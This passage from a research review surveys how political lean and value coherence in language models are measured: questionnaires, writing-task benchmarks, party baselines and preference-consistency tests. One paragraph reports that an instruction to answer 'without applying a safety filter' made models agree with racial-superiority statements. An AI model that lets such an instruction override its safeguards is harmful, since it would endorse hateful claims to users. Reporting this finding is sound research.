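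These results are compatible. Kamal and colleagues asked whether wording changes a given model's score, while Sakhawat and colleagues compared the effect of wording with the gaps between models. Those gaps were wide. On the economic axis, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged +3.0, a clear exception to the usual lean, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged −6.3. A shift of a few tenths of a point from rewording is very small next to that gap of about nine points. Sakhawat and colleagues also changed only a short lead-in, for instance from "What is your view" to "Give your verdict", and kept the longer instructions around it fixed. Their results separate models reliably under one procedure, but a different procedure might shift all the models' scores.

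Debevc and colleagues varied the procedure much more. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and option order. They also ran each model at three levels of compression, which saves memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely. The larger models still leaned left-libertarian on average. Compression had little effect on scores, but changing the language often shifted them by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

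Letting a model write before it chooses an answer can also change its score. Qwen models that reasoned at length first scored 0.33 points further left on economics than the same models in ordinary chat, although the two modes also used different settings. Reasoning first moved the economic score 1.9 points left compared with choosing an option immediately, but that estimate comes from only 12 matching sets of instructions per model.

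The most striking shift came from an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, it raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a scale that spans only three, and agreement with a statement about astrology by 1.20. The instruction probably made the models go along with whatever they read next, rather than making them both racist and superstitious.

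Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 specific issues, including Crimea, Kashmir, the Arab Spring and women's rights, instead of general principles. After asking directly, they added an argument against the model's answer, gave arguments for both sides, or reversed the question. For 18 issues they also asked in the languages of the countries involved. Stances stayed the same in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs (55 per cent). Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral-7B on 19. Changing the language had the largest effect, and models tended to favour the side whose language the question was in. No method changed any model's view that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified.

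The 55 per cent figure probably understates how stable the models are for our purposes, since people also change their minds after hearing an argument, and such changes are not a fault in the measurement. Reversing the question is a cleaner test. A respondent who answers yes to both "Was Russia justified?" and "Was Russia unjustified?" has shown a habit of saying yes rather than a view about Russia.

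### A shared core of values

Some researchers study the values that might produce political opinions. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey covering religion, politics, economics and social life. They coded each question as counting for or against some of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, security, power and universalism. They asked 106 models the questions in 625 described situations, which varied the economic, social and other pressures on the respondent. They also placed about 95,000 human respondents on the same ten scales.

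Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models share a narrow "value core" at the edge of the human range. Most of the leading models came closest to a human type they call the Dynamic Challenger, which scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and fits only 10.5 per cent of the human respondents. Of 21 models they examined closely, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country did. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports a similar result for philosophy. David Freeborn gave several models a survey designed for professional philosophers, and they often agreed with each other where philosophers were divided, though he warns against calling the answers beliefs.

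The comparison with countries is weaker than it looks, because a country's answers vary across many different people, while a model's vary as one system responds to different situations. A single person who took the survey 625 times would probably also vary less than a nation. Zhang and colleagues reply, in effect, that a model should be treated as a population because it was trained on the writing of many people. That is a substantial assumption, and someone who thinks of a model as one respondent will not be surprised that its answers vary so little.

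Their figures also fit poorly with the claim that the most advanced models are the most concentrated. The leading models, which they label closed-source, had an average spread of 0.159, against 0.110 for the open ones. Two of the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, had the widest spreads, at 0.45 and 0.48. Nine of the 12 leading models matched the Dynamic Challenger, but six of those nine came from OpenAI, so part of the shared core may come from having the same developer. The finding that most of these models are unusually far from the average human respondent is better supported. It is not yet a finding about ideology, because a socialist and a free-market liberal can both care a great deal about self-direction.

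### When a score measures the wrong thing

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. A political questionnaire can fail to do this by making an incompetent respondent look moderate. Suppose a model can't make sense of the globalisation statement and gives each answer a probability of 25 per cent. The points cancel out, so the statement contributes zero. If this happens with every statement, the model lands at the exact centre of the map, in the same place as a voter with carefully balanced views.

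A score near the centre of a political map can come from moderate answers or from guessing, and the individual answers help distinguish the two. In Debevc and colleagues' experiment, the smallest Gemma model scored close to the centre, but its likeliest answer was an extreme one for 79 per cent of the economic statements, more than for any of the seven larger models. Half of its answers pointed left and half pointed right, as they would if it were choosing at random. By contrast, when the researchers told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, its share of extreme economic answers fell from 61 to 21 per cent.

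Careless answering doesn't always produce a centrist score. If "strongly disagree" always comes first, a model that always picks the first option scores about 4.4 points towards authoritarianism. Debevc and colleagues cancel this effect by reversing the order of the options and their labels, then averaging the results. This does not help with a model that always agrees, since it will choose "agree" wherever it appears.

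A questionnaire can also record a refusal as an opinion. Suppose a model has a 96 per cent probability of declining to respond to the globalisation statement. The remaining 4 per cent is split into 2.4 for "strongly agree", 1.2 for "agree" and 0.4 for "disagree". Debevc and colleagues' main method uses only the four permitted answers and scales their probabilities up to total 100 per cent, which gives 60, 30 and 10. The statement therefore contributes −0.40, the same as for the willing respondent in the table.

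Other procedures lose refusals in different ways. Sakhawat and colleagues told models to return only an answer code, without explanation, which gave them no way to decline to take a side. Kamal and colleagues discarded a whole test if the model failed to answer some of its statements, which left 2,693 of the 2,880 tests they had planned. A model willing to answer on tax but not on abortion could be recorded as having a view on abortion under the first procedure, or have its whole test excluded under the second.

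It is unclear how much this distorts published scores. When Debevc and colleagues let models write freely before choosing, outright refusals were rare. But 28.6 per cent of the explanations contained qualifying language, most of which is lost when models must choose among four options. They identified this language with a word list, which can't distinguish real hesitation from ordinary caution. Refusals may also be more common in commercial assistants trained to stay out of political arguments.

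### Giving a human test to a model

Even if a model answers every statement competently and willingly, its score may not mean what the same score would mean for a person. One check is whether different tests of the same trait give similar results. Sakhawat and colleagues found that they do for economics. Models' economic scores on the Political Compass Test had correlations above 0.9 (out of a maximum of 1) with their economic scores on each of the other two quizzes.

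The social axis did much worse, with a correlation of only 0.03 with the authority scale of SapplyValues, another of the quizzes, but 0.72 with that quiz's scale for cultural progressivism. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had almost the same social scores on the Political Compass Test, at −6.1 and −5.8, but on SapplyValues GPT-5 scored slightly towards authority and Grok 4 strongly towards liberty. So when a study calls a model "left-libertarian", "libertarian" may mean something closer to "culturally progressive".

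The 0.03 correlation is limited evidence. Apart from Grok 4, the 26 models had fairly similar authority scores, and a correlation is hard to detect when one measure barely varies. Sakhawat and colleagues also did not give the quizzes to people, so the Political Compass Test may fail to separate authority from culture in human respondents too.

If a questionnaire score measures a model's politics, further training on political text might reasonably change it, but training on neutral text should not. Kamal and colleagues trained copies of their four models further on eight datasets, four with strong political content and four without. The neutral datasets shifted the scores about as often as the political ones. Mistral's economic and social scores both moved significantly after training on every dataset. Llama's social score moved after training on all four neutral datasets but only three of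 the four political ones.

Kamal and colleagues say that people, by contrast, do not change their answers when someone reframes a question or shows them mathematical formulae. They did not test any people, and the claim about reframing is doubtful, since psychologists have long known that framing affects human judgement. People and models therefore differ only in degree in their sensitivity to wording. The effect of neutral text is harder to dismiss, because reading equations rarely makes people more left-wing. One possible explanation is that further training changes how a model handles multiple-choice questions, and this change appears in the test results as a political shift.

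The strongest check would be whether questionnaire scores predict how models behave on other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political lean of 1,063 news articles, and the models' questionnaire scores did not significantly predict their rating errors. This result doesn't support the questionnaires, but it is only mild evidence against them, because a modest link would be easy to miss with 26 models, and a model could have political values and still label articles accurately.

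The Political Compass Test's age is another difficulty. Its statements have hardly changed since 2001, and Debevc and colleagues note that they reflect a mainly Western political setting. The statements have also been online long enough that models were probably trained on them, along with discussions of how a socialist or a libertarian should answer. People can rehearse the test too, but most have not read thousands of other people's answers before taking it.

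### What a questionnaire score can support

A good questionnaire study can still establish something definite. Debevc and colleagues' results support the claim that when the largest Gemma model chooses among the four options, with no persona and with varied languages and instructions, its most likely answer is left-leaning on about 71 per cent of the economic statements. This claim is coherent because it specifies the model, the task and the conditions, and it is testable because a repetition that came out near 50 per cent would count against it. "Gemma is left-wing" leaves out the conditions, and a different language or format might produce a different result.

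Even a perfectly stable score would not establish an ideology in Philip Converse's sense, which requires constraint between positions. Adding up the answers into a score hides how they fit together. Two models could both score −4 on economics, one by leaning mildly left on every question and the other by taking hard-left positions on wages and a few right-wing ones on trade. Researchers can recover some of this structure by publishing the separate answers. But to find out whether a model's view on wages supports its view on trade, they would have to change one and see whether the other changed too.

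## Evidence from ordinary writing and advice tasks

People ask chatbots to write essays, explain who a politician is or help them choose a party, but few ask how strongly a chatbot agrees with a statement. A model's political lean on these ordinary tasks may not match its questionnaire score, so *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) tested models on realistic writing requests. Such requests provide better evidence than questionnaires for the public claim that ChatGPT or Grok has a politics, because they are where users would encounter any lean.

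Röttger and colleagues built their test from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They filtered out messages with no political content, grouped the rest by subject and drew up a list of 212 issues, such as marijuana legalisation and AI regulation. They also turned users' writing requests into 3,916 templates by replacing the subject with a blank and keeping the original spelling. Each issue has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Their experiments combined every version with 1,000 of the templates, for a total of 636,000 requests. The range of templates let them check whether a model favours the same side in an essay, a press release and a rap, as it would if it had a stable disposition.

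### Turning an essay into a number

Röttger and colleagues label each essay's stance as only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, or only con, and count refusals separately. Two of them labelled 500 responses by hand and disagreed on 14. They then used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to do the labelling. It sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never confused support with opposition.

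In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) applied the same labels to Swedish texts ahead of Sweden's September 2026 election and converted the labels into points. In one case, they asked Grok for 77 texts on the proposal that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Grok wrote 74 and refused three times.

| Label | Texts | Points each | Total |
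|---|---|---|---|
| Only pro | 11 | +2 | +22 |
| Mostly pro | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neutral or ambivalent | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly con | 17 | −1 | −17 |
| Only con | 20 | −2 | −40 |

The total is −34, so Grok's average is −0.46. The other five models in the study averaged +0.83.

A labelling model may have its own political lean and treat left-leaning text as balanced. The risk is smaller when it only has to decide whether a text is for or against a proposal, since readers of any politics can see that an essay supports a wealth tax. The risk is greater when it has to decide whether an essay is "roughly balanced". Bruinsma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relative of one of the models they were testing, and published before they had finished checking its labels against human ones. However, Röttger and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled their English sample better than Llama did.

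Rozado also scores free text by comparing it with the language of US legislators, building on earlier research that found left-leaning news outlets use more of the terms Democrats favour. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that these readers compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, so they could not simply react to a brand.

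### Left-leaning answers to American questions

Röttger and colleagues tested ten models on 212 neutrally worded issues. On more than 70 per cent of the issues, each model took one stance in at least half of its texts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did so on 180 issues. Its usual stance was neutral on 69 of those, and it consistently took one side on the other 111. Some of these stances are unremarkable, since hardly anyone wants a balanced essay on issues such as domestic violence. But GPT-4o-mini also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, which divide Americans, while it stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion.

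Röttger and colleagues tested whether these stances favoured a party by matching 20 of the issues to questions on iSideWith, a website where millions of volunteers record their political views. They placed models and voters on a scale from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour). On average, the models were 0.27 away from Democratic voters and 0.77 away from Republican voters. On eight issues, the models were more extreme than either party's voters. For example, Democrats on the site split almost evenly over the ethics of the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models were at about −0.5. The site's users are not a random sample of voters, and the 20 issues cover only part of American politics, but these problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

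Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republican and Democratic readers in the US saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Since Democrats saw it too, the result is hard to dismiss as conservatives' readiness to see bias. Readers saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, and their average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral. They rated the models from Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises unbiased answers, as the second most left-leaning.

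The Washington Post's June 2026 test, reported by Schaul, counted arguments instead of asking readers for an overall impression. The six models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Gab's Arya) had no information about the user and were limited to 30 words per answer. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the results ranged from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in 93 per cent. Grok leaned left on average but gave more right-leaning answers than any other model.

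The 30-word limit left little room for a second side, so it may have turned some mild leans into one-sided answers. Two-sided answers were still possible, though, since Gemini almost always included both sides.

### A different result in Sweden

Bruinsma and colleagues took 97 proposals from three Swedish voting advice applications (online quizzes that match voters to parties) and added ten of their own. They translated 77 templates from IssueBench and used neutral, positive and negative versions of each request. In total, they sent 148,302 requests across six models between 30 July and 12 August 2026.

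The voting advice applications also record where Sweden's eight parliamentary parties stand on each proposal, from −2 for complete disagreement to +2 for complete agreement. Bruinsma and colleagues used these scores to calculate the average gap between each model and each party. The table gives some of these gaps, with the parties in order from left to right.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
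|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but often by tiny margins. Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. After Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says that the models often end up somewhere near the middle of Swedish politics.

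That conclusion needs some care, because a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score zero on every proposal, and its distance from a party would depend only on how strongly the party agreed or disagreed. GPT's usual text was neutral on 77 of the 107 issues, so its distances reflect how firm the parties' positions are more than where GPT stands.

The models also tended to argue for whatever proposal they received. On the neutral requests, no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although few people would support both. The wording probably encouraged this. In an English example from Bruinsma and colleagues, the "neutral" request is for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. If some proposals point left and others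 right, arguing for all of them will move a model's score towards the political middle, whatever lean the model has.

Grok is the outlier, and its responses to the gender proposals are the best evidence that its conservative lean is more than a tendency to agree. It took the conservative side on both, opposing the third legal gender and supporting repeal of the Act with a score of +1.92. The evidence on migration and crime is less clear. Grok scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03, and it was more supportive of deportation and of prison for children. But Grok also wrote purely supportive texts more often than any other model, which could explain part of the gap on right-wing proposals.

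In both countries, the models mostly stopped showing their usual lean when the request specified a side. In Sweden, they argued against a proposal in at least 97 per cent of cases when the request called it a bad idea, and for it in 83 to 93 per cent when the request called it a good one. GPT-4o-mini usually complied when asked to write in favour of 167 of the 212 IssueBench issues, and when asked to write against 197 of them. Röttger and colleagues found that the more strongly a model favours something by default, the harder it is to make it argue the opposite. That could be a sign of a real disposition, but some of the pattern probably comes from subjects such as racism, which models condemn by default and often refuse to praise.

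### Why the two countries' results differ

Newer models may be more balanced, which could explain why the Swedish results differ from those of the IssueBench study. Most of the IssueBench models date from 2024, and the Swedish texts from the summer of 2026. But the Post found a clear left slant only weeks before the Swedish test. OpenAI's entry was the most one-sided of the six in the Post's test and the most balanced in the Swedish one. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but a gap of a few weeks is unlikely to explain such a reversal.

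Different reference points cannot explain that reversal either, because both findings concern how often OpenAI's model gives only one side, and neither compares it with a party. The difference in tasks is a more plausible explanation. One model had 30 words to answer a political question in English, while the other had room for several paragraphs on a set subject in Swedish. Running the Post's questions without the word limit, and then in Swedish, would help separate the effects of length and language.

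Reference points matter more for the comparisons with parties. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that Sweden's politics are generally further left than America's, for instance on taxes and welfare, so a text that counts as left-wing in America may be ordinary in Sweden. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly by rescoring their Swedish texts against American voters. The number of parties probably contributes too, because a model that isn't exactly halfway between two parties must be closer to one of them, whereas a system with eight usually has a party near the middle.

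The choice of issues could also hide a political lean. The American comparison uses 20 issues on which the parties' voters differ, while the Swedish list includes electricity price zones and the state monopoly on alcohol sales. A model with firm views on a few divisive subjects can look moderate when those views are averaged with its views on dozens of others.

An average left–right score can hide a chatbot's tendency to favour particular parties. In a Danish experiment reported in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), researchers constructed fictitious voters from election candidates' quiz answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. These parties belong to the left, the centre and the right, so the average could fall near the centre. Yet some models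 never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice, which is a serious problem for those parties and for voters who agree with them.

### Distance from what?

A measurement of slant means little unless we know what point it is measured from. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid choosing a neutral point. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. A typical request was "Tell me about Edward Snowden", which gave no hint that the answer would be examined for opinions. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude, for example, rated its description of Snowden as neutral.

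Buyl and colleagues also tagged the people with 61 labels for causes they supported or opposed, such as equality or the free market, and averaged the ratings for each tag. Differences between models are more informative than a single model's ratings, because a harsh description of a dictator may only reflect what he did, whereas every model described the same people. Compared with American models answering in English, Chinese models answering in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably, and Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists less favourably. Among the American models, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, and Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini.

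This method still uses the other models in the study as its baseline. Calling Gemini progressive here means it was more progressive than its rivals, and adding ten very progressive models would make it look moderate. This may partly explain why Gemini was at the progressive end in 2024 but seemed the least slanted to American readers in 2025 and the most balanced in the Post's test in 2026. Other possible reasons are that Google released new versions in between and that describing people is a different task from arguing about policy.

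Grok's results vary even more with the comparison.

| Study | What Grok was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buyl and colleagues | Other models | At the nationalist end of the American models |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Readers' sense of neutrality | xAI's models the second most left-leaning of eight companies' |
| Schaul | Equal treatment of both sides | Left-leaning on average, but with the most right-leaning answers |
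| Bruinsma and colleagues | Swedish parties | Tied between centre-left and centre-right |

Some of this variation probably reflects real differences between the versions of Grok that the studies used. But the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion even when the texts stay the same. Suppose a model writes 100 texts about a rise in fuel tax, which the country's left-wing party supports and its right-wing party opposes. Fifty texts support the rise, 20 oppose it and 30 are balanced. Subtracting the share against from the share in favour gives a score of +0.3.

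| Baseline | Its position | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space for both sides | 0 | 0.3 to the left |
| Party positions | Left-wing party +1, right-wing party −1 | Closer to the left-wing party |
| Public opinion (70% for, 30% against) | +0.4 | 0.1 to the right |
| Economists (85% for, 15% against) | +0.7 | 0.4 to the right |

In a neighbouring country where 40 per cent of people support the rise and 60 per cent oppose it, public opinion is at −0.2, so the same 100 texts are 0.5 to the left of the public.

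Public opinion is a democratic baseline and fairly easy to measure. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, compared ChatGPT's values with those of the average American and found that they did not match. But a majority can be prejudiced or mistaken. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* reports that the developers of OpinionQA, a test that compares models with survey respondents, warn against treating a perfect match with the public as the goal.

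Party positions are closer to what people argue about at elections, but if a model's slant is measured against them, it would change when a party changed its manifesto, even if the model stayed the same. Experts are a good guide to whether a fuel tax would reduce driving, but they have less authority on whether that benefit justifies the cost to rural commuters.

Giving each side equal space is the simplest standard, and Anthropic tests Claude against a version of it by asking for opposing arguments on the same topic, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. But the standard cannot apply to every topic. Röttger and colleagues list 25 issues involving crime or hateful ideology, including fascism, on which we may want a consistently negative stance. Deciding which subjects deserve two sides is a political choice. In Harrison's account, Hall also worries that careful neutrality could reinforce the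 status quo.

As with questionnaire scores, a narrow claim can still be coherent and testable if it names its baseline. "These models are closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 20 issues" names one, but it doesn't by itself show where the models stand in Swedish politics, or even on other American issues. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) compared models from the US and China in English and Chinese, and likewise concluded that researchers need to measure slant separately for each language and context.

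### Slant and accuracy

A text can be slanted even if all its factual claims are true. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about the death penalty, a model from Alibaba answered that abolition promotes fairness and respects human life. The answer left out victims' families and deterrence, and readers judged it left-leaning. Fact-checking would miss the slant they saw, which was in the choice of arguments. An essay could also treat both sides fairly but misstate the murder rate.

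Combined scores hide this difference. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a Forum AI study in which four leading chatbots' answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90 per cent of the time. Nearly 36 per cent contained at least one factual error. The other failures could come from bias or from poor sources, so the 90 per cent figure does not measure how slanted the chatbots are.

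Reducing perceived slant can also make answers less accurate. Hall accepts that readers can find a wrong answer neutral or a correct one biased, and he suspects that they may hear bias in a model that claims to give them only the facts. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, models told to be neutral used more words like "complex" and "balance", and readers trusted those answers more. That style may improve an answer about the death penalty, where much of the disagreement is about values, but it would worsen an answer about whether vaccines cause autism.

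## Tests of whether a model's values hang together

A model that slants its answers on forty subjects may have forty separate slants, without the constraint that Philip Converse required of a belief system. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2020) develops his distinction between static constraint (some positions predict others) and dynamic constraint (a change in one position changes others). Someone who copied all her opinions from a party leaflet would have plenty of static constraint, but if a friend talked her out of the leaflet's view on rent control, her view on trade might not change.

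Researchers usually measure static constraint in people by correlating the answers of many respondents. This is awkward with models because each model is only one respondent, and different models are often too alike for a correlation to be very informative. Researchers have therefore mostly tested for a more basic property, consistency among a single model's choices.

### Fitting one ranking to many choices

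Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or the United States adopting a carbon tax. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They asked each question in both orders and pooled the results, so a model that always picked A would count as indifferent.

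They then looked for a set of *utilities*, numbers for how much the model favours each outcome, that would account for its choices. Models do not always choose the same way, so each outcome x has an average utility μx and a spread σx. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

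In an invented example, the carbon tax has an average utility of 0.9 and a spread of 0.6, and a rise in interest rates has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The averages differ by 0.7 and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should pick the tax with probability Φ(0.7), or about 76 per cent. If the kayak has an average of −0.3 and a spread of 0.6, the model should pick the rate rise over the kayak 69 per cent of the time, and the tax over the kayak 92 per cent. These predictions would fail if, for example, the model usually picked the kayak over the tax. If its other two choices still went as predicted, its preferences would be circular, and no set of utilities would fit them.

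A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also described larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. They conclude that models develop real value systems, which become more coherent as the models get larger.

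A consistent ranking falls well short of an ideology. Someone could rank a carbon tax first, an abortion ban second and a flat income tax third without contradicting herself, but nobody would guess her second choice from her first. Mazeika and colleagues come closer to Converse's question by comparing the models' utilities for 150 US policy proposals with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages. The profiles differed mainly along a left–right axis, and most of the models were close together. But a single model, Llama 3.3, simulated the politicians, so the left–right pattern may partly reflect how that model represents American politics.

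### Improving one option

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that fitting utilities to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test, because coherent values should also carry over to new choices. If a model really prefers A to B, then except in unusual cases it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

To test this, they had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each of a set of outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into a seven-step ladder, with the original outcome in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders, and they kept the 100 that passed every check. In one check, GPT-5.5 had to put all seven shuffled steps in the intended order.

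Ajayi and colleagues compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements, making each comparison 20 times and reversing the options in half of the trials. This produced about 420,000 choices for each of 16 configurations, each a model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off.

Imagine a ladder about a city's new public hospital, which runs from a leaking building with hardly any doctors to the best hospital in the country. The comparison statement is that the model receives an apartment in New York. The model might choose the hospital this often:

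| Step on the ladder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital chosen, out of 20 trials | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The curve climbs from 10 to 90 per cent but fails the test because the model chose the hospital less often at step 5 than at step 4. To pass, a curve must never fall from one step to the next, a property called *strict monotonicity*. Each configuration has 3,000 curves, one for each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement. On average, 59.5 per cent of a configuration's curves passed. The pass rate ranged from 10.1 per cent, for a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained, to 80.1 per cent, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

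Most models respond when an outcome improves, but their preferences often fall at some steps along the way. The upward trend was statistically significant in 77.2 per cent of the curves, and for about 95 per cent of the ladders, knowing the step helped to predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held back, so the models were not choosing at random.

Reasoning reduced the slips in all three sizes of GPT-5.4.

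| Model | Curves passing, reasoning off | Curves passing, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

It also helped Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super slightly, but GLM-4.5's assistant version dropped from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Size had a less consistent effect, and the middle GPT-5.4 model scored higher than the largest one in both columns. This counts against the claim that coherence grows with scale, but only weakly, because the evidence comes mostly from one model family and developers often train small models on the output of larger ones.

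The models did worst on personal freedom and religion. Without reasoning, 38 per cent of the curves on personal freedom and 40 per cent of those on religion passed, compared with 68 per cent for "life and species". With reasoning, the figures were 39, 43 and 89 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that on contested subjects the models reproduce the contradictions in their training text. That may be right, but only three ladders concern personal freedom and only one concerns religion, so a single badly written ladder could explain the religion score. The 29 ladders on US politics and policies are a much better sample, and their average falls between these extremes.

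### Is the ladder test too strict?

In the hospital example, changing just one of the 140 answers, at step 5, in favour of the hospital would have turned a fail into a pass. If a model's true probability of choosing the hospital rose evenly from 10 to 90 per cent, and each trial were an independent draw, more than half of its curves would fail by chance alone.

The real noise is probably smaller. Ajayi and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer each time, and report that models tended to choose the same side in nearly all trials of a pair. A failed curve may therefore mean that the model consistently chose the hospital at step 4 and rejected it at step 5. Still, a fairer score would count only reversals too large to be chance. Ajayi and colleagues define such a measure but base their main conclusion on the strict one.

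The ladders themselves could also be at fault. The audit checked, among other things, whether each step changed only the intended property. Of the 146 ladders, nine clearly passed, 22 clearly failed, and the other 115 were inconclusive but stayed eligible. The best defence of the ladders is that when the tested models saw two steps of the same ladder side by side, they picked the step the ladder ranked higher about 97 per cent of the time. And a model that prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to the apartment, and the apartment to step 5 has inconsistent preferences even if the ladder is poorly made.

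Mazeika and colleagues hardly ever found this kind of circle in the largest models. The two results are compatible because three outcomes picked at random usually differ a lot in value, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value. Someone who would never choose a kayak over a cure for cancer might still waver between two similar flats.

The test is too lenient on flat curves, which pass because they never fall. Opus 4.6 earned the top score with curves that barely rose, and with reasoning on, only 58 per cent of its curves had a significant upward trend, the smallest share of any configuration. A flat curve can be sensible, since no improvement to a kayak should make it preferable to saving a child's life. But a model that ignores the ladder can also produce flat curves, so a high score does not necessarily reflect orderly preferences. Reasoning also reduced the share of significant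 trends in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of its apparent benefit may come from flatter curves.

The lowest score is also puzzling. Ajayi and colleagues attribute it to a strong trend in the wrong direction, yet they found a significant upward trend in 87 per cent of that model's curves. Without this model, the average pass rate would be 62.8 per cent.

So the 59.5 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how coherent models are. The contradiction between the models' direct and indirect choices is more convincing, and it undermines the inference that a model has settled values because a utility function fits its choices well. For political claims, this matters most when the options are close. A model might reliably prefer generous welfare to none but have no steady view about which of two similar benefit reforms is better.

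### Changing one opinion and watching the others

To test dynamic constraint, a researcher has to change one opinion without directly changing the others. Coppock and Green did this by asking people to read one of four published opinion articles, which argued for libertarian positions on rail and road funding, a flat tax, veterans' healthcare and Wall Street respectively. A control group read none. Everyone then answered four questions on each subject. If a general distrust of government ties these opinions together, the article about veterans' healthcare should also change views on tax.

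The articles changed opinions on their own subjects in 39 of 48 tests, but on other subjects in only 9 of 144, and none of those nine results stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests. The average effect on other subjects was 1.4 per cent of the direct effect. One of the three samples consisted of 2,181 "elites", including congressional staff, journalists and political professionals. Their opinions on different subjects were more closely correlated than the public's (0.22, against 0.06 and 0.00 in the two public samples), but the articles did not change their opinions on other subjects either. This result is less certain, because its margin of error allows for an effect on other subjects of about a quarter of the direct effect.

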